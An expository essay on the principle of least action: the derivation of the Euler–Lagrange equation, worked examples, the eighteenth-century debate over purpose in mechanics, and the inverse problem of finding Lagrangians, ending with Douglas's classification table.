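# Non-unique Lagrangians and the debate over purpose in least-action principles

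## Action, Lagrangians and the question of purpose

The principle of least action distinguishes the motion a physical system actually makes from all other conceivable motions. It assigns a number, called the action, to every path between two positions in a set time. The actual path is one for which small changes to the path leave the action the same, to a first approximation. For a thrown ball or an orbiting planet, the principle predicts the same motion as Newton's laws, and physicists have extended it to electromagnetism and relativity.

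People have argued about what the principle of least action means since it was introduced. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who proposed the first version in the 1740s, thought it worthy of a wise creator, and a stone that always takes the path of least action does look a little as if it had an aim. Many physicists since then have treated the principle as only a convenient rewriting of Newton's laws. The idea of an aim also faces a mathematical difficulty, because the same motion can come from several quite different Lagrangians, the functions from which the action is computed. The stone's path therefore may not determine which quantity it is supposed to be minimizing.

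### From a path to an equation of motion

Take an object that moves up and down a vertical line. A path is a function y(t) that gives its height at every moment between a start time t₁ and an end time t₂. Any smooth curve counts, including curves that no real object would follow. A Lagrangian is a function L(y, v, t) of the position y, the velocity v = dy/dt and sometimes the time. In textbook mechanics it is kinetic energy minus potential energy,

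L = ½mv² − V(y),

where m is the mass and V(y) the potential energy at height y. The action S is the number that results from integrating the Lagrangian along the path from start to finish:

S = ∫ L(y, v, t) dt, from t₁ to t₂.

The minus sign looks odd at first, since the sum of the two energies stays constant during the flight. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in *A special lecture*, a chapter of his *Lectures on Physics*, that the integrand is no longer kinetic minus potential energy when a particle moves close to the speed of light. He said that physicists find the right action for a new case by trial and error, working from equations they already know.

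The action S is stationary at a path when no small change to the path that keeps both endpoints fixed alters S to first order. A change of size ε may then shift S by an amount proportional to ε², but not by an amount proportional to ε. Every path that minimizes the action is stationary, because if a small deviation changed S in proportion to ε, the opposite deviation would change S by the same amount with the opposite sign, and one of the two would lower S. However, a stationary path need not minimize the action.

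Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange found in the 1750s how to turn this condition on a whole path into an equation that holds at each instant. Compare the path y(t) with a neighbour y(t) + εη(t), where η(t) is any smooth function that is zero at t₁ and at t₂. Adding εη to the height adds ε dη/dt to the velocity. The Lagrangian depends on both, so to first order the action changes by

δS = ε ∫ [ (∂L/∂y) η + (∂L/∂v) dη/dt ] dt.

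Here ∂L/∂y is the rate at which L changes with position alone, and ∂L/∂v the rate at which it changes with velocity alone. The trouble is that the formula contains both η and its slope, and nobody can choose those two independently. Integration by parts removes the slope:

∫ (∂L/∂v)(dη/dt) dt = [ (∂L/∂v) η ] − ∫ (d/dt ∂L/∂v) η dt.

The first term on the right is a difference between values at the two ends of the path. Since η is zero at both ends, the term vanishes, and this is the step that needs fixed endpoints. What remains is

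δS = ε ∫ [ ∂L/∂y − d/dt (∂L/∂v) ] η dt.

For a stationary action this has to be zero whatever η is. So choose an η that is zero everywhere except for a narrow bump around one moment. The integral then depends only on the bracket near that moment, and the bracket must be zero there. The bump can sit anywhere, so the bracket must be zero all along the path:

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂y.

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. The converse also holds, because if the bracket is zero everywhere, δS is zero for every η. A path therefore satisfies the equation exactly when its action is stationary. For L = ½mv² − V(y), the left side is the rate of change of the momentum mv and the right side is the force, −dV/dy, so the equation is Newton's second law.

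### A ball in the air for two seconds

A 1 kg ball leaves the ground and returns to it 2 seconds later, with gravitational acceleration g = 10 m/s². At a height of y metres its potential energy is 10y joules, so its Lagrangian is L = ½v² − 10y, and the Euler–Lagrange equation gives a constant acceleration of −10 m/s². The only path with that acceleration that starts and ends at height zero is y = 5t(2 − t), which peaks at 5 metres after one second.

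We can compare this flight with others of the same general shape, y = a·t(2 − t), where a is the peak height. The velocity is 2a(1 − t). Over the two seconds, the kinetic energy integrates to 4a²/3 and the potential energy to 40a/3, so the action is S = (4a² − 40a)/3.

| Peak height a | Kinetic part | Potential part | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 53.3 | −32 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
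| 6 | 48 | 80 | −32 |
| 10 | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

Greater height lowers the action because potential energy is subtracted. But a higher flight in the same two seconds must be faster, and kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed. The two effects balance at a = 5, where the action is nearly flat, so changing a to 4.9 or 5.1 raises the action by only 0.013. Starting from a = 4, a change of the same size has a much larger effect, with the action falling by about 0.25 at 4.1 and rising by about 0.28 at 3.9.

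A ball that climbed at constant speed to 5 metres and came down at the same speed would have an action of −25, which is also higher than that of the true flight. No path has a lower action than the true one in this case. Because the potential energy is proportional to height, adding a deviation η to the true flight adds exactly ½∫(dη/dt)² dt to the action, and that is never negative.

*Principle of Least Action Interactive* (Taylor and Tuleja, 2003) presents this kind of search as a classroom exercise. An apple goes up and comes back after 3 seconds. Its path is made of straight segments, and the student drags the joints between them up and down, one at a time, until the action stops falling. The search takes patience because moving one joint changes the best place for its neighbours. For the 2-second ball, the same method with a joint every half second gives heights of 3.75, 5 and 3.75 metres,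 which lie on the true path. The action is −31.25, and more joints bring it closer to −33.3.

### Moment by moment, or all at once

Newton's law describes the ball's flight one instant at a time. The ball starts at height 0 with an upward speed of 10, and the law gives the acceleration, which determines the speed and height a moment later, and so on until the ball lands at t = 2. The action principle takes the heights and times of launch and landing as given and compares complete flights between them, so the launch speed of 10 is part of the answer.

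In *The Universe is not a Computer*, Wharton (2012) emphasizes this exchange of inputs and outputs. Wharton, himself a physicist, argues that a law of motion is only the middle step of a calculation, and that the inputs and outputs still differ even when the laws agree. He is replying to other physicists, who often dismiss the difference because the action principle implies the ordinary law of motion.

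A computation by Strang, Caruso and Greydanus (2023), in *Nature's Cost Function*, bears this out. They fixed both ends of a path and had a computer repeatedly shift the points in between in the direction that lowered the action. On six systems, from free fall to the inner planets, the results were nearly identical to those of step-by-step simulation. This was an easy test, since they began from the simulated path plus random noise and stopped the search early. When they let the pendulum search run on, it left the expected motion and settled on one in which the pendulum swings up, hangs there and falls into the required final position. That motion also obeys Newton's laws, but with a different total energy. The two endpoints allowed both motions, whereas a starting position and velocity would have allowed only one.

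Feynman's *A special lecture* explains how a condition on a whole flight can agree with a law that refers only to the present instant. If the whole path has the least action, so does every piece of it, compared with other paths between that piece's ends. Otherwise, swapping in a better piece would lower the total. For shorter and shorter pieces, the potential energy far away no longer matters, only its slope at that spot, which is the force. The jointed path gives a numerical example. At the lowest action, each joint's height depends only on its two neighbours and equals their average height plus 1.25 metres (gΔt²/2, for half-second steps Δt). For the middle joint, that is 3.75 + 1.25 = 5 metres.

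### Why the whole-path description suggests purpose

The puzzle arose in optics before it arose in mechanics. Glick, in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, begins with Pierre de Fermat's demonstration in 1662 that light travels by the path that takes the least time. Light is slower in water than in air, so a ray from a lamp to a point under water bends at the surface and covers more of its distance in air. A lifeguard who wants to reach a swimmer quickly also runs along the beach for a while before getting into the water, but the lifeguard can see the swimmer. Glick quotes Feynman's question about how the light finds the quickest path, "how does it find out?", and Feynman wondered whether it smells the nearby paths and compares them. He worried because the least-time rule, unlike a law of cause and effect in which one thing happens and then the next, seems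 to depend on the destination before the journey has begun.

Mechanics is easily described in the same terms. Terekhovich (2015) writes in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* that the final state appears to determine the path that leads to it, while granting that no object literally chooses or calculates anything.

The terms of this dispute come from Aristotle. An efficient cause is where a change comes from, and a final cause is what the change is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates both with the casting of a bronze statue. The efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting that the sculptor has mastered, and the final cause is the statue, since the sculptor makes the mould and pours the metal for its sake. An explanation that appeals to an end is teleological, from the Greek *telos*, and it does not have to involve a mind. Aristotle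 held that animals grow sharp front teeth for biting and broad molars for chewing, without supposing that anyone or anything planned them. He did insist that an end be good, so the last stage of a process is not necessarily an end.

In mechanics, the force on the ball at each moment is the natural candidate for an efficient cause. On a teleological reading of the action principle, the ball instead moves as it does in order to achieve an end, a least or stationary action.

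Glick distinguishes that claim from one easily confused with it, that the ball moves as it does in order to land where it lands, and rejects the second. The landing is a premise of the calculation, just as the launch is, and the principle gives no reason why the ball should end up there. If we take t = 1.5 as the final moment of the two-second flight, when the ball is 3.75 metres up and falling, the action principle picks out the same motion up to then. But nobody would say that the ball moved as it did in order to reach that point in mid-air.

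If there is a goal, then, it has to be the stationary value of the action. That value is a property of the whole path, so the ball has not reached the goal at any point in its flight. Glick objects to placing the goal within the flight by calling each point the best one for getting to the endpoint, because "best" is then relative to an endpoint with no merit of its own. The objection seems right, but it counts only against a teleology of good outcomes, and Glick leaves room for a looser kind in which the goal is a feature of the entire process. Gondran and Gondran (2012), in *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature*, trace the appearance of final causes to the fixed endpoints. On their account, an observer uses the form of the action with fixed endpoints to reconstruct a trajectory afterwards, while motion in nature seems to follow another form, which needs only initial conditions.

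A parallel question arises in machine learning, where people choose the quantity to minimize before the process starts. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a number computed from the network's errors, usually as an average over the training examples (*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, 2026). Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way: new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss. Strang and colleagues' search was also gradient descent, with the action as the loss and the points of the path as the parameters. Repeated steps trace a path through the space of possible parameters, and one can ask whether that path shows what training aims at. Even for plain gradient descent, "the loss" is not quite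 an accurate answer. According to *Learning the identity* (2026), when the steps have finite size, the parameters follow, to leading order, a modified objective equal to the loss plus a quarter of the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. For stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random samples of the data, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) asks what function the algorithm is "actually minimizing".

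## Maupertuis, Euler and the first case for purpose in mechanics

René Descartes published the law of refraction in 1637. When light passes from air into water, the sine of its angle from the perpendicular to the surface in air, divided by the sine of that angle in water, is the same for every ray. Descartes derived the law by comparing light to tennis balls hit through thin cloth. Fermat thought this argument was fallacious and set out to refute the law itself. *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (McDonough 2009) reports that Fermat was astonished to find that the principle of least time led to the same law.

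With modern tools the derivation is short. Let light travel at speed u in air and w in water, from a lamp at A to a point B under the surface, crossing at R. The trip takes a time AR/u + RB/w. Now shift R a small distance d along the surface, towards B. The stretch in air grows by d sin α and the stretch in water shrinks by d sin β, where α and β are the angles to the perpendicular. On the quickest path the gain and the loss in time cancel, so

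sin α / u = sin β / w.

The ratio of the sines is therefore u/w for every ray.

Descartes's followers had two objections to Fermat's principle of least time. They believed that light travels faster in water than in air, in which case the quickest path would bend the wrong way. They also pointed to concave mirrors, where light sometimes takes the longest of the available paths. Fermat proposed comparing such a path with paths reflected from a flat mirror that touches the curved one at the point of reflection, but they thought this was ad hoc.

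### Leibniz's most determined path

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had an answer to both objections. He published a first version in 1682 and wrote a fuller one, the *Tentamen anagogicum*, in the 1690s, but it was not printed until the nineteenth century. He held that a ray takes the "most determined" path, the one that is unique with respect to a quantity he called ease, the length of the path multiplied by the resistance of the medium. Near the top or bottom of a curve, every height occurs twice, once on each side, except at the turning point, where it occurs only once. Leibniz's calculus finds that point by setting the slope to zero, whether the point is a maximum or a minimum. Concave mirrors were therefore no exception, and because ease is not time, Leibniz could agree with the Cartesians about the speed of light in water.

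Descartes had wanted to exclude final causes from physics, and Leibniz replied that giving them up would deprive physicists of a way to make discoveries. He thought every natural phenomenon had a mechanical explanation, and that final causes offered a second and often easier route to the same truths. Critics objected that a ray of light knows nothing about where it is going. Leibniz answered that its path follows from a law of nature, which requires no more foresight of the ray than the laws of collision require of a ball.

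McDonough calls this a thin notion of teleology. Unlike Aristotle's, it requires neither an inner striving nor any benefit to the ray, but it does require that the behaviour adjust to circumstances. If someone tilts the mirror, the ray strikes it somewhere else and still arrives by the easiest path, much as a bear goes round a barrier to reach the honey.

### Maupertuis's expense of nature

Maupertuis, a French champion of Newton, published a law of equilibrium in 1740. It stated that a certain sum is at a maximum or a minimum when bodies are at rest, and he attached no purpose to it. He first introduced purpose in a 1744 paper on light. He shared the belief that light speeds up in water, so he had to reject least time, and he also asked why light should prefer saving time to saving distance. According to *The Tension Between the Mathematical and Metaphysical Strands of Maupertuis' Principle*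 (Van den Abbeel, 2017), he concluded that light saves neither and follows the path of least action. By action he meant each distance multiplied by the speed over it, added up along the path. For Maupertuis, this was the true expense of nature, which nature kept as low as possible.

The action for the ray from A to B is u·AR + w·RB. Shifting R as before gives u sin α = w sin β, so the ratio sin α / sin β is again constant, but it is now w/u instead of u/w.

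The measured ratio for air and water is about 4/3. To get it, Fermat has to assume that light travels in water at three quarters of its speed in air. If the speed in air is 1, the time is AR + (4/3)RB. Maupertuis has to assume that light travels 4/3 times as fast in water as in air, which makes his action AR + (4/3)RB as well. Leibniz's ease is also the same if water resists light 4/3 times as much as air. All three used the same expression but disagreed about what it measured. They could not determine from the shape of the ray whether light was minimizing time or action, but they could have done so by measuring its speed. In the mid-nineteenth century, Fizeau and Foucault found that light is faster in air, as Fermat had assumed.

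For a body of mass m the quantity becomes ∫mv ds, the momentum added up over the length of the path. It is closely related to the action S, the integral of kinetic minus potential energy. Since ds = v dt, it equals ∫mv² dt, the integral of twice the kinetic energy. Twice the kinetic energy is the Lagrangian plus the total energy E, so when energy is conserved

∫mv ds = S + E(t₂ − t₁).

For the 1 kg ball that stays in the air for two seconds, S is −33.3 and E is 50, which makes ∫mv ds equal to 66.7. The version with S compares paths that all take the same time, while the version with ∫mv ds compares paths that all have the same energy but may take different times.

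Leonhard Euler reached the same integral independently and probably earlier, in an appendix to a book on curves, also published in 1744. He applied it to a particle under various forces and asserted that it is a minimum. He hoped that someone would derive this from metaphysics by inquiring into final causes, but he did not do so himself, and he always credited Maupertuis with priority. Scholars disagree about how much of the metaphysics Euler believed. Panza (1995), in *De la nature épargnante aux forces généreuses*, holds that Maupertuis saw action as a real quantity that God minimizes, while Euler saw it as a mathematical form. Lyssy argues that both men thought nature itself economical.

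In 1746, as the new president of the Berlin Academy, Maupertuis extended the principle of least action to collisions and levers and based a proof of God's existence on it. He was dismissive of the usual proofs from the marvels of nature, remarking that the wonderful development of a fly only produces an insect that annoys people and is then eaten by a bird or caught in a spider's web. He thought evidence of God's wisdom had to come from laws without exceptions. Meer's *Between Old and New Teleology* describes this as a deliberate break with an older teleology based on particular marvels.

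Storni, in *Maupertuis's Principle of Least Action*, finds the proof circular: the laws of motion rest on the best principle because God is their author, and the best evidence that God is their author is that they rest on such a principle. Storni also notes that Leibniz wanted final causes to lead to new results, while Maupertuis used his principle to unify known laws.

### Whether anything is saved

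Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, identifies three conditions that the claim had to meet: action has to be a kind of resource or budget, natural processes have to minimize it, and the principle has to cover all physical processes. These conditions fit together reasonably well when stated in words, and a philosopher could hardly have disproved them, but problems arose once Maupertuis and Euler wrote down a formula.

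Maupertuis described action as a fund that nature saves. Money has a zero, and spending it differs from receiving it. Euler observed in 1753 that neither the sign nor the scale of the action affects the calculation, and that the action may contain an arbitrary constant. A path that makes ∫mv ds stationary also makes 7∫mv ds, ∫mv ds + 1000 and −∫mv ds stationary. The sign does more damage to Maupertuis's analogy than the scale or the constant, since a thrifty buyer can tell which of two goods is cheaper in any currency, even if every price includes the same fixed fee. Reversing the sign turns the path of least action into the path of greatest action, yet leaves the equation of motion unchanged.

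The form of the expression raised a further doubt. Maupertuis argued that nature should have to expend more to move a larger mass, or to move it faster or farther. That is plausible, but many other formulas also increase with mass, speed and distance. The mathematician Patrick d'Arcy pointed out that ∫mv ds equals ∫mv² dt. Leibniz had called mv² living force (*vis viva*) and taught that it is conserved. It was therefore unclear whether nature really expended momentum summed over distance or living force summed over time, and whether it minimized action or conserved it.

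D'Arcy's second question is less awkward than it sounds, because a quantity can stay constant from moment to moment and still add up to different totals on a quick path and a slow one. His first question is harder, and Jean le Rond d'Alembert put it more generally in the *Encyclopédie* in 1754. He argued that one can combine space and time in any number of ways and call any of the results action, without making the metaphysical idea behind the word any clearer.

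### The concave mirror and the pinned bar

In the 1750s, d'Alembert and d'Arcy used the Cartesians' counterexample to Fermat against Maupertuis. Light travels at a constant speed in air, so the path of least action there is the shortest one.

Suppose light travels from F to f, two points 6 metres apart, by way of a mirror whose lowest point M is 4 metres below the midpoint between them. F and f are each 5 metres from M, so the path through M is 10 metres long. By symmetry, the two halves of the path make equal angles with the mirror at M, so light reflects there. We can test whether this path is the shortest by drawing the ellipse through M with foci F and f. The distances from any point on this ellipse to the two foci add up to 10 metres. The sum is larger for points outside the ellipse and smaller for points inside it.

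A flat mirror touches the ellipse at M and otherwise lies outside it, so every other point of reflection gives a longer path. A round bowl of radius 4 metres, centred midway between F and f, also touches the ellipse at M, but it curves more sharply and lies inside, so every other point of reflection gives a shorter path.

| Point of reflection | Flat mirror | Round mirror |
|---|---|---|
| M | 10 m | 10 m |
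| 2.4 m to the side of M | 10.76 m | 9.53 m |

Light reflects at M in both mirrors. In the round mirror, its path is the longest of those that run straight to the mirror and then straight to f.

Euler had found his own case in statics. A rigid bar turns about its midpoint, with a weight hanging from one end. The other end presses against a frictionless wall, which keeps the weighted end up. The bar is in equilibrium, but the potential energy, which Euler called the effort, is at a maximum.

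A defender of Maupertuis had a reply to the example of the bar. The equilibrium is unstable, so a small push brings the weight down. Perhaps nature only prefers a minimum and tends towards it. This explains the bar, but it means that nature can have ends it fails to reach. It doesn't explain the mirror, since a ray reflected at M does not shift towards a shorter path.

Veldman sketches a possible defence here too. The bowl has no shortest path near M, so one could say that nature chooses a minimum wherever the geometry allows one. This defence does not look promising. If the bowl is extended to a complete sphere, there is a minimum, an 8-metre path that runs along the line through F and f, reflects at the end of the diameter and comes back. Light takes that path, but it also takes the 10-metre one. The defender would have to add that nature chooses only among neighbouring paths, and it is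 hard to see why it would ignore a shorter path farther away if its aim were economy.

### One principle or three

Maupertuis thought his principle was better than its rivals because it was universal. However, a body at rest has no path and its action is zero, so the formula gives no information about equilibrium. In a collision, the unknown is the velocity afterwards, and comparing paths does not supply it. Maupertuis therefore wrote new versions of the formula for these two cases.

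| Problem | What varies | What has to be least |
|---|---|---|
| Light | the path | ∫v ds |
| Collision of hard bodies | the common final velocity v | m₁(v₁ − v)² + m₂(v − v₂)² |
| Lever of length L | the distance z from m₁ to the pivot | m₁z² + m₂(L − z)² |

The formulas give the right answers. If a hard 2 kg body moving at 3 m/s runs into a 1 kg body at rest and the two continue together, the collision formula has its minimum value of 6 at v = 2 m/s, compared with 6.75 at 1.5 or 2.5 m/s. Conservation of momentum also requires a final velocity of 2 m/s. For masses of 3 kg and 1 kg on a 4-metre lever, the third formula puts the pivot 1 metre from the heavier mass, which is where they balance.

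But the quantity minimized and the set of possibilities differ between the three rows. To get from distance times speed to the square of a speed, Maupertuis had to take the distance covered in a unit of time, a choice that his biographer David Beeson calls arbitrary. The lever is the oddest case because the experimenter, not nature, chooses where to put the pivot, even if the formula gives the point of balance.

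Euler saw the difficulty and tried to prove that the law of equilibrium and the law for moving bodies were equivalent. Veldman follows the 1753 proof in detail. It assumes that living force is conserved, which already restricts the principle. It also assumes that if nature keeps the effort small in equilibrium, it must keep the sum of efforts small over a whole motion. No mathematical theorem justifies that step, and Euler defended it by appealing to nature's intention to be sparing. The result had the wrong sign. He had shown that a constant minus ∫mv ds is a minimum, which makes ∫mv ds itself a maximum. (When energy is conserved, a body moves fastest where its potential energy is lowest, so keeping the total effort down makes ∫mv ds larger.) Euler replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is "of no consequence in Nature itself", although his proof had relied on nature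 being sparing.

### From the König affair to Lagrange

By then the argument had become a public quarrel. In 1751 Samuel König, a mathematician and former friend of Maupertuis, attacked the principle as false and, citing a letter supposedly by Leibniz, as plagiarized. The Berlin Academy, under Euler's direction, declared the letter a forgery, and Voltaire ridiculed Maupertuis in the *Diatribe du docteur Akakia*, as doc.surf's *Maupertuis's principle* recounts. Maupertuis never gave up the idea of purpose. Euler published his last defences of it in 1753. In a letter of 1760 for a general audience, he presented the principle as a consequence of the impenetrability of bodies.

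In 1760 Joseph-Louis Lagrange changed the principle's standing by proving it from the laws of mechanics. He showed that, for any system of bodies that conserves its energy, the sum of the integrals ∫mv ds is, in the words of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Maupertuis principle*, "always a maximum or a minimum". The modern test for distinguishing maxima, minima and cases that are neither came later. Together with the conservation of living force, the principle yielded the equations of motion for every such problem, which Maupertuis's three formulas had never done. In 1788 Lagrange denied that the principle was at all metaphysical and called it "a simple result of the laws of Mechanics". He kept the name "least action" while calling it improper, and he mocked those who thought such vague and arbitrary labels could turn results of mechanics into final causes.

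### What refuted the idea

Veldman concludes that mathematics refuted Maupertuis's metaphysics. The attempt to write "nature spends as little as possible" as a formula produced requirements that no single formula could meet. The refutation did not depend on showing that final causes are absurd in general, or on finding an experiment that contradicted Maupertuis.

The concave mirror refuted the literal claim that light always minimizes action. An older view, which Veldman traces to the historian Matthias Schramm among others, is that this objection was enough on its own. But it was about ninety years old by the time d'Alembert used it, and it had not kept Maupertuis or Euler from proposing the principle. D'Alembert mentioned it only briefly, in an article mostly about other difficulties. A defender who had only the mirror to answer could have weakened the claim a little. That is much harder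 when all three conditions apply, because a principle with exceptions for mirrors is no longer universal.

Veldman's account seems right about the arguments but less secure about what changed people's minds. Much of the evidence that Euler changed his mind is that he stopped writing about purpose, but he stopped just after a bitter public dispute, which is reason enough to drop a subject. Veldman acknowledges that Euler never retracted the idea in print. The word "inconsistent" also needs care. Maupertuis's need for three formulas shows that he had not found a universal principle, and Lagrange's proof went a good way towards supplying one. But Lagrange's version covers maxima as well as minima, which is a problem for anyone who believes that nature is thrifty.

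In a later essay McDonough argues that purpose played a real part in Enlightenment physics, contrary to the usual story that the Scientific Revolution had eliminated it. This is compatible with most of what Veldman says. The hope of finding nature's economy led Maupertuis to a principle that physicists still use, and Veldman describes how one version of that hope failed within about a decade.

McDonough's earlier case for Leibniz is the more serious challenge, since Leibniz never claimed that nature saves anything. His weaker position requires only that some quantity be an extremum, of either kind. An arbitrary sign or zero point doesn't undermine this view, and the concave mirror supports it. McDonough thinks that modern philosophers have dismissed it too quickly. They might object that real purposes involve something good for the thing that has them, but they also describe heat-seeking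 missiles as goal-directed, even though a missile is destroyed when it reaches its target.

But d'Alembert's complaint about arbitrary combinations of space and time exposes a problem with the weaker position. If any quantity will do, every path is an extremum of something, since any path minimizes the total squared distance from itself. The Leibnizian claim has content only if one quantity, chosen in advance, is extremal for all the motions a system can make. Preferably, no other quantity would meet this condition.

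## When equations of motion have a Lagrangian

A Lagrangian for a system is a single function L(t, x, v) whose action is stationary for exactly the motions that the system's equations allow. Some systems have no Lagrangian, and the inverse problem is to decide whether given equations of motion have one.

The usual starting point is a law that fixes the acceleration:

ẍ = f(t, x, ẋ).

Each dot stands for a rate of change, so ẋ is the velocity v and ẍ is the acceleration. For the ball in the air, f is −10. For a weight on a spring with friction, f = −ω²x − γv, where ω² is the spring's stiffness divided by the mass and γ measures the friction. A system with n coordinates has n such equations, and each f may depend on all the positions and velocities.

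### Why a multiplier is allowed

With one coordinate, the Euler–Lagrange equation written out in full is

(∂²L/∂v²) ẍ + (∂²L/∂x∂v) v + ∂²L/∂t∂v − ∂L/∂x = 0.

In an Euler–Lagrange equation, the acceleration is multiplied by a factor. For the textbook Lagrangian that factor is the mass, so the equation reads mẍ = F instead of ẍ = F/m. Both versions have the same solutions, so we should ask whether g(ẍ − f) is the left side of an Euler–Lagrange equation for some multiplier g that is never zero. Requiring g = 1 would be too strict. Comparing the terms in ẍ shows that g has to be ∂²L/∂v².

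Hermann von Helmholtz asked in 1887 whether equations of motion have a Lagrangian exactly as written. Do and Prince (2014), in *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations*, credit the version that allows a multiplier to Arthur Hirsch, who wrote a decade later. A linear equation passes Helmholtz's stricter test only if it has a symmetry called self-adjointness, which a friction term destroys. *Time-reflection nonlocal equations from PT-symmetric oscillator pairs* (2026) points out that an equation with friction can still have a Lagrangian after it is multiplied by a suitable factor.

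### One coordinate: always

The terms without ẍ must match as well, so a Lagrangian has to satisfy

∂L/∂x − ∂²L/∂t∂v − v ∂²L/∂x∂v = g f.

Differentiate this with respect to v. On the left, ∂²L/∂x∂v appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, and the rest is −∂g/∂t − v ∂g/∂x. Hence

∂g/∂t + v ∂g/∂x + f ∂g/∂v + g ∂f/∂v = 0.

The first three terms add up to the rate at which g changes along an actual motion, so the condition is

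dg/dt + g ∂f/∂v = 0.

This has a solution for every f. Along any one motion, it simply says that g grows or shrinks at the relative rate −∂f/∂v. Choose a non-zero value of g for each position and velocity at time zero, and let it grow or shrink along the motion that starts there. Only one motion passes through each combination of time, position and velocity, so this defines g without conflict, and exponential growth or decay never reaches zero. (If some motions run off to infinity in a finite time, the construction may work only for a limited period.)

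Another reason is easier to picture. If we plot many copies of the system as dots on a chart of velocity against position, the density of the dots obeys the same equation as g as the copies move. Any initial density leads to some later density, whatever the law of motion.

Integrating g twice with respect to v gives a candidate for L. This candidate may not satisfy the other requirement, but the condition on g guarantees that the mismatch does not depend on v, so adding a function of t and x to L removes it. Textbooks usually credit this result to Gaston Darboux, who published it in 1894. But Nikolai Sonin had solved the problem in 1886, a year before Helmholtz posed it, according to the timeline in Do and Prince's *The inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2020).

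The weight on a spring with friction shows how the recipe works. Here ∂f/∂v = −γ, so a constant g fails, and the condition becomes dg/dt = γg. The simplest solution is g = e^{γt}, which gives

L = e^{γt}(½ẋ² − ½ω²x²).

To check this, note that ∂L/∂v is e^{γt}ẋ, which changes at the rate e^{γt}(ẍ + γẋ), while ∂L/∂x is −e^{γt}ω²x. Setting the two equal and cancelling the exponential gives ẍ + γẋ + ω²x = 0. (Gitman and Kupriyanov (2007), in *On the action principle for a system of differential equations*, print an exponent twice as large, but their own condition on the multiplier gives this one.)

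So friction does not rule out a Lagrangian, though this one is hardly kinetic minus potential energy. If γ is 0.1 per second, the same stretch of motion counts 2.7 times as much towards the action when it happens ten seconds later. It is hard to think of anything nature might aim to minimize that would grow in this way. No moment is special either, since starting the clock at another time only multiplies L by a constant. The same Lagrangian also appears in work on training neural networks with momentum.

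### Several coordinates: the Helmholtz conditions

With n coordinates, the multiplier is a matrix with entries g_ab = ∂²L/∂v_a∂v_b. The single unknown function L must now satisfy n Euler–Lagrange equations, so one would expect a Lagrangian to exist only in exceptional cases. The American mathematician Jesse Douglas worked out exactly when one exists for n = 2. Douglas (1941) remarks in *Solution of the Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations* that mathematicians had always presumed that most systems have no Lagrangian, but that nobody had ever proved that a particular system lacks one.

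The tests are known as the Helmholtz conditions. To state them, write A for the matrix of the derivatives ∂f_a/∂v_b and B for the matrix of the derivatives ∂f_a/∂x_b. In the form that goes back to Douglas, they require a matrix g such that

1. g_ab = g_ba, and the determinant of g is not zero;
2. ∂g_ab/∂v_c = ∂g_ac/∂v_b;
3. dg/dt + ½(gA + Aᵀg) = 0, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged;
4. gΦ is symmetric, where Φ = ½ dA/dt − ¼A² − B.

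A Lagrangian exists if and only if some g meets all four.

The first two conditions hold because g consists of second derivatives of a single function, and the order of differentiation does not matter. The determinant must not be zero because the Euler–Lagrange equations must determine every acceleration. Without that requirement, g = 0 would always satisfy the conditions. Lagrangians that are total time derivatives have g = 0, and they make every path stationary.

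Condition 3 is the matrix version of the one-dimensional condition. It relates the multiplier at one moment to the multiplier at the next along each motion. *Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians* (2026) notes that the determinant of g therefore obeys the one-dimensional condition, with the sum of the derivatives ∂f_a/∂v_a in place of ∂f/∂v.

Condition 4 places no restriction in one dimension, where every matrix has a single entry and is therefore symmetric. The matrix Φ describes how neighbouring motions accelerate towards or away from each other. If f does not depend on velocity and g is the identity matrix, then Φ is −B and condition 4 becomes ∂f_a/∂x_b = ∂f_b/∂x_a, the familiar test of whether a force comes from a potential. In general, the condition is looser than that test, because a different g may satisfy it where the identity fails, although sometimes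 no g does.

### A pair of equations with no Lagrangian

Douglas found that the following pair has no Lagrangian, and Gitman and Kupriyanov give a short proof:

ẍ + ẏ = 0, ÿ + y = 0.

The coordinate y oscillates as if on a spring, independently of x, while the velocity of y accelerates x. The only non-zero entry of A is −1, in the top right corner, and the only non-zero entry of B is −1, in the bottom right corner. Since A² = 0 and A is constant, Φ = −B. The multiplier has entries p and q in the top row and q and r in the bottom row.

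The top right entry of gΦ is then q, and the bottom left entry is 0. Condition 4 makes them equal, so q = 0. The off-diagonal part of condition 3 is dq/dt − ½p = 0. Since q is always zero, p must be zero too. The determinant pr − q² is therefore zero, and condition 1 fails.

The spring and the one-way influence of y on x rule out a Lagrangian only in combination. If we remove the spring, the equations become ẍ + ẏ = 0 and ÿ = 0, which have the Lagrangian L = ẋẏ + ½tẏ². Varying x gives ÿ = 0, and varying y gives ẍ + ẏ + tÿ = 0, which reduces to ẍ + ẏ = 0 because ÿ = 0. If we instead keep the spring and remove the influence, L = ½ẋ² + ½ẏ² − ½y² works.

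### Douglas's classification

For two coordinates, condition 4 is a single linear equation in p, q and r. Because it must hold at all times, differentiating it along the motion and using condition 3 gives a second linear equation. Repeating the step gives a third. Douglas sorted all pairs of equations of motion by how many of these three linear equations are independent.

| Case | Independent equations | Lagrangian? | Example |
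|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | always | ẍ = F(ẏ), ÿ = 0, for any F |
| II | 1 | sometimes | ẍ = F(t, x, ẋ), ÿ = G(t, y, ẏ): yes |
| III | 2 | sometimes | ẍ = −ẏ, ÿ = −y: no |
| IV | 3 | never | ẍ = x² + y², ÿ = x |

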